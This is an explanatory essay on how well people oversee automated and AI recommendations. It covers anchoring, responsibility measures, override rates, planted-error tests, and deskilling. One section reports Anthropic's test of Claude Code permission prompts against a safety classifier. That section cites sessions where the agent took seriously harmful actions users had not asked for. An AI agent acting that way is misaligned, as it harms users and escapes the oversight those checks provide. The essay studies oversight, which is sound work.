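An experiment from October 2026 seems to contradict this pattern, but its participants read written descriptions of images, in which someone had already found the lump and described its shape. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases, each with a right or a wrong estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents recommended the correct next step in 45.3 per cent of cases, compared with 77.3 per cent when it was right. Advanced residents' results barely changed, at 89.3 compared with 90.7 per cent, and falsely low estimates for cancers didn't mislead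 them. A false "low risk" couldn't stop residents from noticing a lump that was already described on the page. They only had to compare a percentage with the written findings, which their training had taught them to do.

Suggestions can do harm, but they also help when they draw the eye to the right place. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at the regions that contained real lesions.

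### Seeing the score first

Psychologists call the pull of an initial figure or answer on later judgement *anchoring*. It is hard to distinguish from good sense, because a reliable second opinion ought to change people's minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with an AI's figure. The researchers modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the two. Under one time condition, the expert's own figure had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41; under the other, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The experts moved towards the AI's figure whether this improved their estimate or made it worse, although giving it nearly half the weight might be sensible if the AI's figures were good.

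Varying the order of evidence helps separate anchoring from reasonable trust. Someone who weighed only the content of two pieces of evidence would reach the same answer whichever came first. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after reading user reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced them more when they read it first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Since the summary was no more informative when read first, its extra influence must have come from its position.

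Researchers have only recently begun to run such experiments with AI advice on harder decisions. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, still listed the timing of advice as a question to examine. Yan (2026) examined it in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a study of trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely volunteered answers but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that this pupil was disengaged.

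One group recorded a judgement before seeing the advice, and the other saw the advice at the outset. Half of the advice was misleading. When it was misleading, the group that judged first had 1.9 times the odds of giving the answer that a panel of experts preferred, and was much less likely to copy the bad advice completely.

People who judge first can anchor on their own answer and then reject good advice. Yan found no statistically significant loss when the advice was good, but the odds ratio was 0.82 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), so the data are compatible with no loss or a fairly large one.

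*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) did find a loss, though with a different procedure. Eighty people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They saw the AI's answer either immediately or only if they asked for it, which they did about a quarter of the time. Their overall accuracy was the same either way. When the AI was right, they did better if they saw its answer immediately. When it was wrong, they did slightly better if they had to ask, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody had to commit to an answer before asking, so this was a weaker version of judging first.

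The error rates may explain much of the difference between the two results. Yan's advice was wrong half the time, and the face-matching AI was wrong only 7.5 per cent of the time. Suppose that judging first prevents errors in a proportion *g* of the cases in which the machine is wrong and causes errors in a proportion *l* of those in which it is right. If the machine's error rate is *p*, judging first improves accuracy when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*. If *g* is 15 per cent and *l* is 1 per cent, it improves accuracy when the machine is wrong in more than one case in 16. Judge-first rules, which Pesapane calls the cheapest available protection against anchoring, are therefore most useful where a machine is often wrong or where nobody knows how often it is wrong.

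Such a rule also can't guarantee that people think when they see the machine's answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked residents who had judged mammograms before seeing the AI's answer why they revised their judgements. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI pointed out, which is a good reason to look again. Others trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, that trust was the main reason.

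### Measurements that a person can check

A tennis umpire who doubts a machine's reading that a ball landed out can watch a replay. The replay shows the ball landing, takes a few seconds to watch and doesn't depend on the machine's reading. If it shows the ball on the line, the umpire knows the reading was wrong.

A judge who doubts that a defendant has a 70 per cent chance of reoffending has no comparable way to check. If she releases him and he commits no crime, that doesn't show that the figure was wrong, because 30 in every 100 such defendants should commit none. If she detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done. She can estimate the risk herself, but her estimate is also a prediction and can't show whether the first one was right.

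Someone with records of many defendants could test whether about 70 in 100 of those with this score reoffend. But those records contain the crimes the police detected, and as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, the police watch some groups more closely than others. The tester must also choose a standard of fairness. One standard, *calibration*, requires a given score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. Another, *equalised odds*, requires the software to be right equally often about people with the same actual outcome, whatever their group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that many such standards cannot hold at the same time. Whether the score passes may therefore depend on a choice the judge had no part in.

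*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a person who must decide solely on automated input that they can't evaluate independently. That person may have full authority to refuse recommendations but no grounds for refusing one rather than another. In the notation for the caseworker's decision, *h*(*m*, *e*), this person's evidence *e* contains nothing that could show the machine's recommendation *m* to be wrong.

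Most measurements fall between the replay and the risk score in how easily a person can check them. Someone with the training and time can check a mammogram, although final proof may require a biopsy or years of follow-up. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could have checked every suggestion they saw, but many evidently didn't check well enough.

A person can still have something to decide even when they can't check the score. The judge may know that the defendant had a stroke last week, which isn't in the software's records yet. She can't tell whether 70 per cent was right before the stroke, but she has good reason to think it is too high now. She can also ask what crime the 70 per cent refers to, and whether that risk justifies keeping him in a cell. The score can't settle whether the risk justifies detention, but a court rule that detains everyone above 60 per cent would take that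 decision away from her.

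## Can the human share of a decision be measured?

A judge who can still ask whether a 70 per cent risk justifies jail has some share in the decision, while a caseworker who confirms every fraud score without reading it has none. Most people who work with such software fall between the two, and researchers have proposed several ways to quantify their share. Researchers can measure fairly well how much outcomes depend on the person, but find it much harder to measure whether that influence comes from judgement.

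### A share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, built the most exact of these measures. It is based on how well an observer who sees everything the machine did could guess the outcome. If the observer would always guess right, the person added nothing. The more uncertain the observer remains, the larger the person's share.

The model measures uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. A result that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If an office pays 80 of every 100 claims, the next result is easier to guess than a coin toss, and its entropy is 0.72 bits. Entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all possible results, where *p* is the probability of each result.

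Let *Z* be the outcome and *Y* the machine's variables, which include the readings it took, its analysis of them and the action it selected. The person's share is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the entropy that remains for someone who already knows *Y*. The share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them. For a person who accepts or rejects a single recommendation, Douer and Meyer reduce *Y* to that recommendation.

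Suppose the benefits software recommends paying 800 of 1,000 claims and stopping 200. A caseworker reverses 3 per cent of each type of recommendation, or 24 payments and 6 stops, so the office pays 782 claims and stops 218. The uncertainty about the decision on a claim is 0.756 bits for an observer who knows nothing about that claim, but falls to 0.194 bits once the observer knows the recommendation, because the odds that the caseworker followed it are 97 to 3. The human share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty, or about 0.26.

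| What the caseworker does | Uncertainty once the recommendation is known | Total uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Reverses 3% of each kind | 0.194 | 0.756 | 0.26 |
| Tosses a coin for each claim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |

The caseworker reversed 3 per cent of the recommendations, but her share is 0.26 because rare reversals are surprising and account for many bits. The share is therefore not the percentage of claims she decided. It also depends on the mix of recommendations. If the software recommended paying 950 claims and stopping 50, reversing 3 per cent would give her a share of 0.50, while with an even split it would give her 0.19. So two offices can't compare their caseworkers' shares unless their software recommends payment at similar rates.

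The coin-tosser gets the highest possible share because nothing about the machine helps anyone to guess what she will do. Douer and Meyer assume that no noise arises inside the system, so all the remaining uncertainty counts as the person's contribution, including her slips and moods. Two caseworkers who each reverse 24 payments and 6 stops both have a share of 0.26, even if one reads the files and finds, for instance, that a claimant moved four times to escape a violent partner, while the other picks her 30 claims with dice. The colleague who read all 1,000 files and agreed with the machine each time has a share of 0. The formula therefore measures influence and not judgement. In the earlier notation, *h*(*m*, *e*), it shows whether the caseworker's entry *h* varies while the recommendation *m* stays the same, but not whether the evidence *e* is the reason.

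The full formula is stricter than the short one because its *Y* includes the machine's readings as well as its recommendation. Suppose the caseworker restores payment to every claimant with a child under five, and the software had the children's ages on record. An observer with those records could predict each of her reversals, so her share would be 0 by the full formula, although she changed who got paid. Douer and Meyer want to measure a person's *unique* contribution, and they conclude that it is significant only where the person supplements or exceeds what the machine can do, for example through independent information.

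They also use the model to predict a person's share before anyone builds the system. Their example is a weapon that detects and classifies targets but leaves the final decision to engage to an operator. They assume the operator is ideally rational and knows how reliable the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. The share is the same whether the operator has to authorise each attack or can only abort it, if there is no time pressure.

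The prediction changes if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. An operator who considers hitting a civilian vehicle far worse than the designers did has reason to discount the machine's advice, even if its sensors are very accurate. When the machine is three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raises the operator's predicted share of the decision from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

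### Predicted, measured and felt

Real people aren't ideally rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 90 students. The students played factory quality inspectors. For each product, they saw a rectangle whose height was an imperfect sign of whether the product was defective, and a red or green light from a classification system. They accepted or rejected the product and immediately learned whether they were right.

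The researchers made the task harder for some students by increasing the overlap between the heights of good and defective products. A weak system gave the right light for 69 per cent of products and a strong one for 87 per cent. Students working alone could at best match the weak system on the harder task and the strong one on the easier task. For each combination of task and system, Douer and Meyer compared the share their model predicted with the share they calculated from the students' choices. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the system and turned the answers into a "felt" share on a scale from 1 to 7.

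| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, but set to flag far more products | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The last system missed almost no defects but showed a red light for 65 per cent of the good products. As the model predicted, students relied on it much less than on the other strong system.

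Across the six rows, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, but a correlation can be high even when the figures are far apart. In both experiments, weak students with the strong system took nearly four times the share the model prescribed. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that they overrated their own ability. They would have done better to copy the light, because the system alone told good products from bad more reliably than they did. A larger human share can therefore go with poorer decisions.

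The felt shares also followed the measured ones closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Asking staff how much they contribute may be less reliable, because the students got feedback after every product, while a caseworker may never learn whether the claimant she cut off was honest. The students' felt share also seemed to depend more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they actually contributed. If the same is true at work, a caseworker who overrates the software would probably misjudge her own contribution.

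Self-reported trust has a similar weakness. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They point out that people may express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right, and that people who distrust a system may still have to rely on it.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations a person rejects. An office can calculate it easily from its logs because it doesn't require knowing the right answer to any claim, but this also makes the rate hard to interpret.

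Suppose the software is wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims. A perfect reviewer would override 2 per cent of its recommendations. A reviewer who overrode 20 claims at random would have the same override rate, but would probably correct none of the errors and would spoil about 20 sound decisions. A rate of 0 shows that every recommendation was approved, but not whether anyone read the files. If the rate falls over a year, the software may have improved or the staff may have given up. High rates are no easier to interpret, since the racist admissions officer overrides often and for bad reasons.

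Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight counted how often people agreed with the AI and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. Neither count separates following good advice from following bad advice. Sixteen of the studies measured accuracy, which doesn't show why a person was right. They may have recognised good advice, or they may have happened to reach the same answer as the machine on their own.

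To separate these cases, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without the machine. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave their own answer, saw the advice and could then revise. This design lets researchers calculate two more informative rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the machine was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the machine was wrong.

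Two hypothetical caseworkers each disagree with the software on 100 claims. The software is right on 60 of them and the caseworker on 40. Both caseworkers give way on 75 claims, so they would look the same in a log of how often each changed her mind. The first gives way on all 60 claims where the software is right and on 15 where it is wrong. Her relative AI reliance is 100 per cent, her relative self-reliance is 63 per cent, and she ends up right on 85 claims. The second gives way on 45 claims where the software is right and on 30 where it is wrong. Her rates are 75 and 25 per cent, and she ends up right on only 55 claims, fewer than the 60 she would have got right by always following the software.

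These rates take a lot of work to measure because someone has to establish the right answer in each case. Checking a claim for fraud may take an investigation, and no one can find out whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. Asking people to answer first also changes the work being measured. Yan's trainee teachers copied bad advice less often when they judged first, so a caseworker who has to record her own view for a study may be more independent during the study than she usually is. Most of the evidence also comes from unusual conditions, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven only simulated an AI.

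### Weight of advice and planted errors

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure how far the person's estimate moved toward the advice. The *weight of advice* is the change from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If a caseworker thinks a claimant was overpaid by £400, the software suggests £600 and she settles on £450, the weight is 50/200, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

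This measure is more sensitive than an override rate because it also captures people who move only partway toward the advice. But it is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, and an average can mislead. A caseworker with an average weight of 0.5 may always settle halfway between her estimate and the software's, or she may copy the software on half her claims and ignore it on the rest. The measure also doesn't show whether the advice deserved the weight it was given, which was the problem with the pathology experts who estimated tumour cells.

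When the right answers aren't known, the office can test a caseworker by planting errors. It adds claims with deliberately wrong recommendations to her queue and counts how many she corrects. The share she corrects is her catch rate, the most direct test of whether her review would stop a mistake. Unlike an override rate, it can show that someone has stopped reading.

The tester also has to count how many correct recommendations the caseworker rejects, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors. If she catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. Planting hundreds would narrow that range, but it would also make errors far more common than in her normal work and might put her on guard. And a tester can plant only the errors they have thought of. Someone who believed that spending was a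 fair stand-in for sickness would not have planted the case of a patient whose low score accurately reflected cost but understated need.

### A scale for 250,000 conversations

The measures so far work well for a person who reviews recommendations one at a time. They work poorly when someone spends an hour writing a contract with a chatbot, because there is no single recommendation to accept or reject. The *Human Agency Scale*, which a Stanford team led by Yijia Shao proposed in 2025, ranks whole tasks by how much human involvement they need. At level 1 the AI handles the task alone, at level 2 it needs minimal human input, and at level 3 the human and the AI are equal partners. At level 4 the human leads and the AI assists, and at level 5 the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

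Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the scale to 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, from two weeks in April and May 2026. They placed 72 per cent at level 4 and 18.2 per cent at the two AI-led levels, 1 and 2, combined. Those two levels accounted for 58.7 per cent of conversations about making presentation slides, but 4.9 per cent of those about personal medical guidance. Nearly every kind of task included conversations at all five levels, so the task alone did not determine the user's role.

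The 72 per cent figure is less encouraging than it sounds. An AI model assigned the levels, and its instructions defined "human leads" as a case where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", which is close to the definition of a gate. A user who had to supply a missing document and then copied the result unread could count as leading. The definition of Level 3 requires the human and AI together to outperform either alone, which nobody can tell from a transcript.

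The researchers did little to check the model's labels. For each set of categories, they compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from another collection. The two sets of labels agreed 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. For privacy reasons, they saw only grouped results from Claude and could not check labels against the conversations. The sample also left out Anthropic's agent products, where people hand over longer stretches of work, so the figure doesn't describe AI use in general.

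Shao and colleagues also classified what users did with the output, which is better evidence of their judgement. Users took it unchanged in 21 per cent of the conversations with the lowest stakes and in 13 per cent of those with the highest. Reworking it was the most common response at every level of stakes, but it was less common at the highest level than at the one below, and more users simply asked for explanations. The researchers interpret this in one place as closer scrutiny and in another as a possible weakening of oversight. Either could be right, because a transcript ends before the user decides what to do with the answer.

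### Who proposes and who selects

A single level for a whole task also hides that one party may propose an option while the other selects it, a distinction that matters more as AI systems produce more of the options. Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Atria Dawn*, recorded proposals and selections separately while developing an AI model with the help of AI agents. In 55.4 per cent of decisions about methods or parameters, an AI proposed the option and a human selected it. Humans made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of all decisions of this kind. For decisions about goals or scope, AI systems supplied only 16.9 per cent of the proposals.

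These figures illustrate the distinction but are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. They come from 56 people describing their own work on one project, and were published in the paper that introduced the project's product. People may well remember making the decisions themselves even when they didn't.

Even an accurate count of final choices would, by itself, be weak evidence of human influence. The caseworker who confirms 1,000 scores without reading them makes the final choice every time. Choosing among options gives a person real influence only if the options differ in ways that matter and the person can tell the difference. If a drafting tool offers the editor of the hotel guide three descriptions and none mentions the unfenced pool, she can choose freely among them and still publish a bad entry. Recording how often she writes a fourth version or sends all three back would reveal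 more about her influence.

People also make choices before any case arrives, and measures of the reviewer's share easily misattribute them. In Douer and Meyer's formula, a preset threshold counts as part of the machine's share. But the benefits office's managers set that threshold, so when a caseworker's share is 0.26, some of the remaining 0.74 belongs to the managers.

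## Do people in the loop catch the machine's errors, and do they stay able to?

People who must approve a machine's proposals often miss the bad ones, though how many they miss depends on what else they are doing and what they know about the case. Planting errors tests this directly, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports one large test of this kind. The announcement explains why Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing software, would by default no longer ask many users for permission for each action.

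### One dangerous command

Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it first shows a permission prompt and waits for the user's approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything harmful.

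Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the share of dangerous commands they caught is hard to interpret. In ordinary use, people refuse 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands about that often, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent at the start of a session, but barely after 50 prompts.

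The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue or growing habit, but it may partly be because the testers who had answered 50 prompts were quick clickers from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random points. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, and someone with a company database to lose might read more carefully. But the command was clearly dangerous, and people who know they are being evaluated have some reason to take care.

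Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a second AI system that checks each proposed action and blocks those that look harmful. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that it would have allowed. These figures imply that the testers caught 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, where their review was most needed.

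The company had an interest in this result. It was arguing for fewer prompts, which let the agent work longer without interruption, and it reports that business customers who use the new mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). It also built the classifier, which targets irreversible and destructive actions. If the planted commands were mostly of that kind, the test suited the classifier. This is a reason to discount the 89 per cent more than the 13.6 per cent, since a clearly dangerous command should also be easy for a person to catch.

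Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in the new mode. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and they may use manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode led to harm overall.

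### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of single permission prompts. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Users may reject a plan because they want the job done differently, not because they have caught an error. Still, the contrast between plans and single commands suggests that people exercise judgement when they have a view about what they are asked to approve. A plan sets out what the agent will build and how, and users usually know what they want built. A single command is one technical step in a method they have already accepted, and refusing it delays their own work.

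Reading every command also brings little reward. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A user would read for nearly three hours, on average, to find one dangerous command, and seeing so many harmless ones would make reading seem unnecessary. It may be reasonable for the user to stop reading to save time, but the prompt then no longer protects anyone.

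Many users had already stopped approving each command. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. About 62 per cent of users had skipped the prompts altogether or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. This is perhaps a better argument for the company's change than its experiment, because the alternative to an automatic check for these users was often no check at all.

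### Frequent overrides that gave little protection

The testers rarely refused anything, whereas managers in a European experiment went against the machine's advice nearly half the time. Even so, the managers didn't protect applicants from discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 participants who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

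The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, which measured how well they would do a "job". Each also received a loan, which the researchers tripled, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men and Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

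Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Some had no software, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. Those with software saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers had told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the advice. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic software as the fair software, and didn't follow either very closely. When the software gave one applicant a much better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that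 the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

Even so, the generic software made the outcomes more discriminatory. Italian applicants did worse when professionals used it. Without software, professionals had tended to favour women, and both versions of the software shifted their choices towards men. Gaudeul and colleagues are inconsistent about how large this shift was with the generic version. In their summary they report a new bias against women, but in their detailed analysis they report only that the existing bias against men shrank. A weak influence can have this effect because it pulls many decisions in the same direction, though a manager reviewing her own 12 choices would hardly notice it.

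These professionals were free to disagree with the software and had been warned about what was wrong. But they lacked a good basis for their own judgement, since those who worked without software chose applicants no better than random selection would have. They also had a financial reason not to correct the bias, because the researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following the software. In later interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

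On Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight, the professionals had causal power but perhaps not the fitting intentions. Some followed their own prejudices and overrode the fair software to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. Those preferences affected choices about as much with software as without it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an official summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for people who have little evidence and no reward for fairness, but it does not show what reviewers with more evidence or such a reward would do.

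### Screeners who departed from wrong scores

Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did rather better. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The screeners hear allegations of abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, software gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. If the score for removal risk reached 18, the software labelled an investigation "mandatory", but a screener could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

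The county later found a fault that had fed the software wrong values, often zero where a family had a record. Most of the resulting errors were small. The researchers calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score shown on the screen. This gave them something like a test with planted errors in real families' cases, which no researcher could ethically have arranged.

Screeners sent 66 per cent of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, but only 57 per cent of those that the software had labelled by mistake. If they had followed the label blindly, the two rates would have been the same. The nine-point difference protected some families, but screeners still sent most of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation.

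Screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. They investigated families that should have had the "mandatory" label but didn't at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

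A correctly calculated score is still only a prediction, so the screeners' agreement with it doesn't prove they were right. Social workers' later decisions provide some further evidence. When they visited families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The screeners apparently picked out families that the social workers also judged to need help.

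De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that people can recognise and correct a machine's mistakes. The screeners may instead have simply given some weight to the score and some to the caller's account, which would lead them to depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones without ever suspecting a fault. Either way, their decisions varied with the evidence as well as with the score, which is what agency requires. But because they may not have noticed the errors, no one should rely on screeners like these to report that the software is broken.

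### What the screeners had

The screeners' main advantage was that they could see evidence other than the score. They had the call itself and time to open the county's records, which still held the correct information about a family when the software was reading zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it.

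The call may explain why they were better at correcting low scores than high ones. When the county's software gave a family too low a score, a worried teacher or neighbour might be describing what was wrong over the phone. Readers in the British breast-screening experiment showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because nothing on their screens pointed to a cancer that the tool had missed.

Access to evidence can't fully explain the difference, though, because Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command. They had no need to form an opinion about it, since their job was to write software and the prompts interrupted that work. Screeners have to decide about a family, and the score is one item they consider. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, whose job was likewise to judge the image, did far better than the testers when the machine was wrong. The tasks are too different for a strict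 comparison, but the results fit the idea that people catch more errors when the decision under review is their own work. The stakes differed too, since the screeners could harm a child by making a mistake, while the test posed no risk of harm.

The screeners were trained in the task rather than in AI, which may matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment was similar to that training, in that it told people what was wrong with the software but gave them no better way to judge an applicant.

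It may also have helped that the screeners saw only a number, without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the values behind the score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged staff from opening the original records. They could not test this or any other explanation, because they studied decisions that staff had already made. They also ask whether a screener who started work after the software arrived would do as well. If the experienced screeners were relying on skills from the years before the score, their advantage may be temporary.

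### The ironies of automation

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the central irony in Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation": the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least ready to intervene when it matters most.

Suppose the benefits office lets its software settle the 990 easiest claims in every 1,000 and sends the other ten to the caseworker. She can then give her attention to the claims that need it, but she learned what an ordinary file looks like from the easy ones. Without them, she may find it harder to see what is strange about the other ten. She also gets less practice in using her judgement, even though the claims she still decides are the hardest.

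A caseworker who relies on a machine probably loses skill over months or years, but she can lose *situation awareness*, her grasp of what is happening at the moment, within an afternoon if she stops following the work. Even a highly skilled caseworker can make a poor decision when she has just been handed a claim whose history she doesn't know.

Improving the software doesn't remove the problem, because when it fails less often, the caseworker steps in less often and gets even less practice. The office also finds it easier to believe that her role is a formality. Total harm may still fall, because she has fewer failures to catch. Bainbridge's irony concerns how well a person can handle the remaining failures, and it doesn't imply that an office would be better off without the software.

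### Detection rates after the machine is gone

Researchers can test whether people lose skill by measuring how well they work without the machine before and after a period of using it. Colonoscopy suits this test because doctors already record an *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). AI software can mark suspicious areas on the video during an examination.

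Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If the fall reflects lost skill, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

The study observed doctors over time and did not randomly assign some of them to work without AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the result. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have been different. In a later Norwegian trial, detection rates varied widely between groups of patients. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that before and during AI use, doctors found a polyp of at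 least 5 millimetres in 56 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 per cent of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 in every 100 patients had come from the second group instead of the first, the overall rate would have been six points lower without any change in the doctors' skill. That would be a large change in the mix of patients, and researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, but not for those they haven't.

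Pedersen and colleagues tested for both learning and deskilling. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
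| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Afterwards, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, once the analysis took account of who had performed each examination (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The group's unadjusted average stayed somewhat higher than at the start, but it was raised by the fact that the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but found neither lasting improvement nor deskilling.

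The trial is evidence against a large loss, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Across all 13 doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 29.7 to about 26 per cent. The drop that Budzyń and colleagues observed is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, below that interval.

However, the two studies counted different things. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier randomised trial in which AI helped doctors most with small adenomas, including those of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors come to depend on software to find the smallest growths, the loss of skill could show up in the adenoma detection rate but would mostly not show up in the Norwegian measure.

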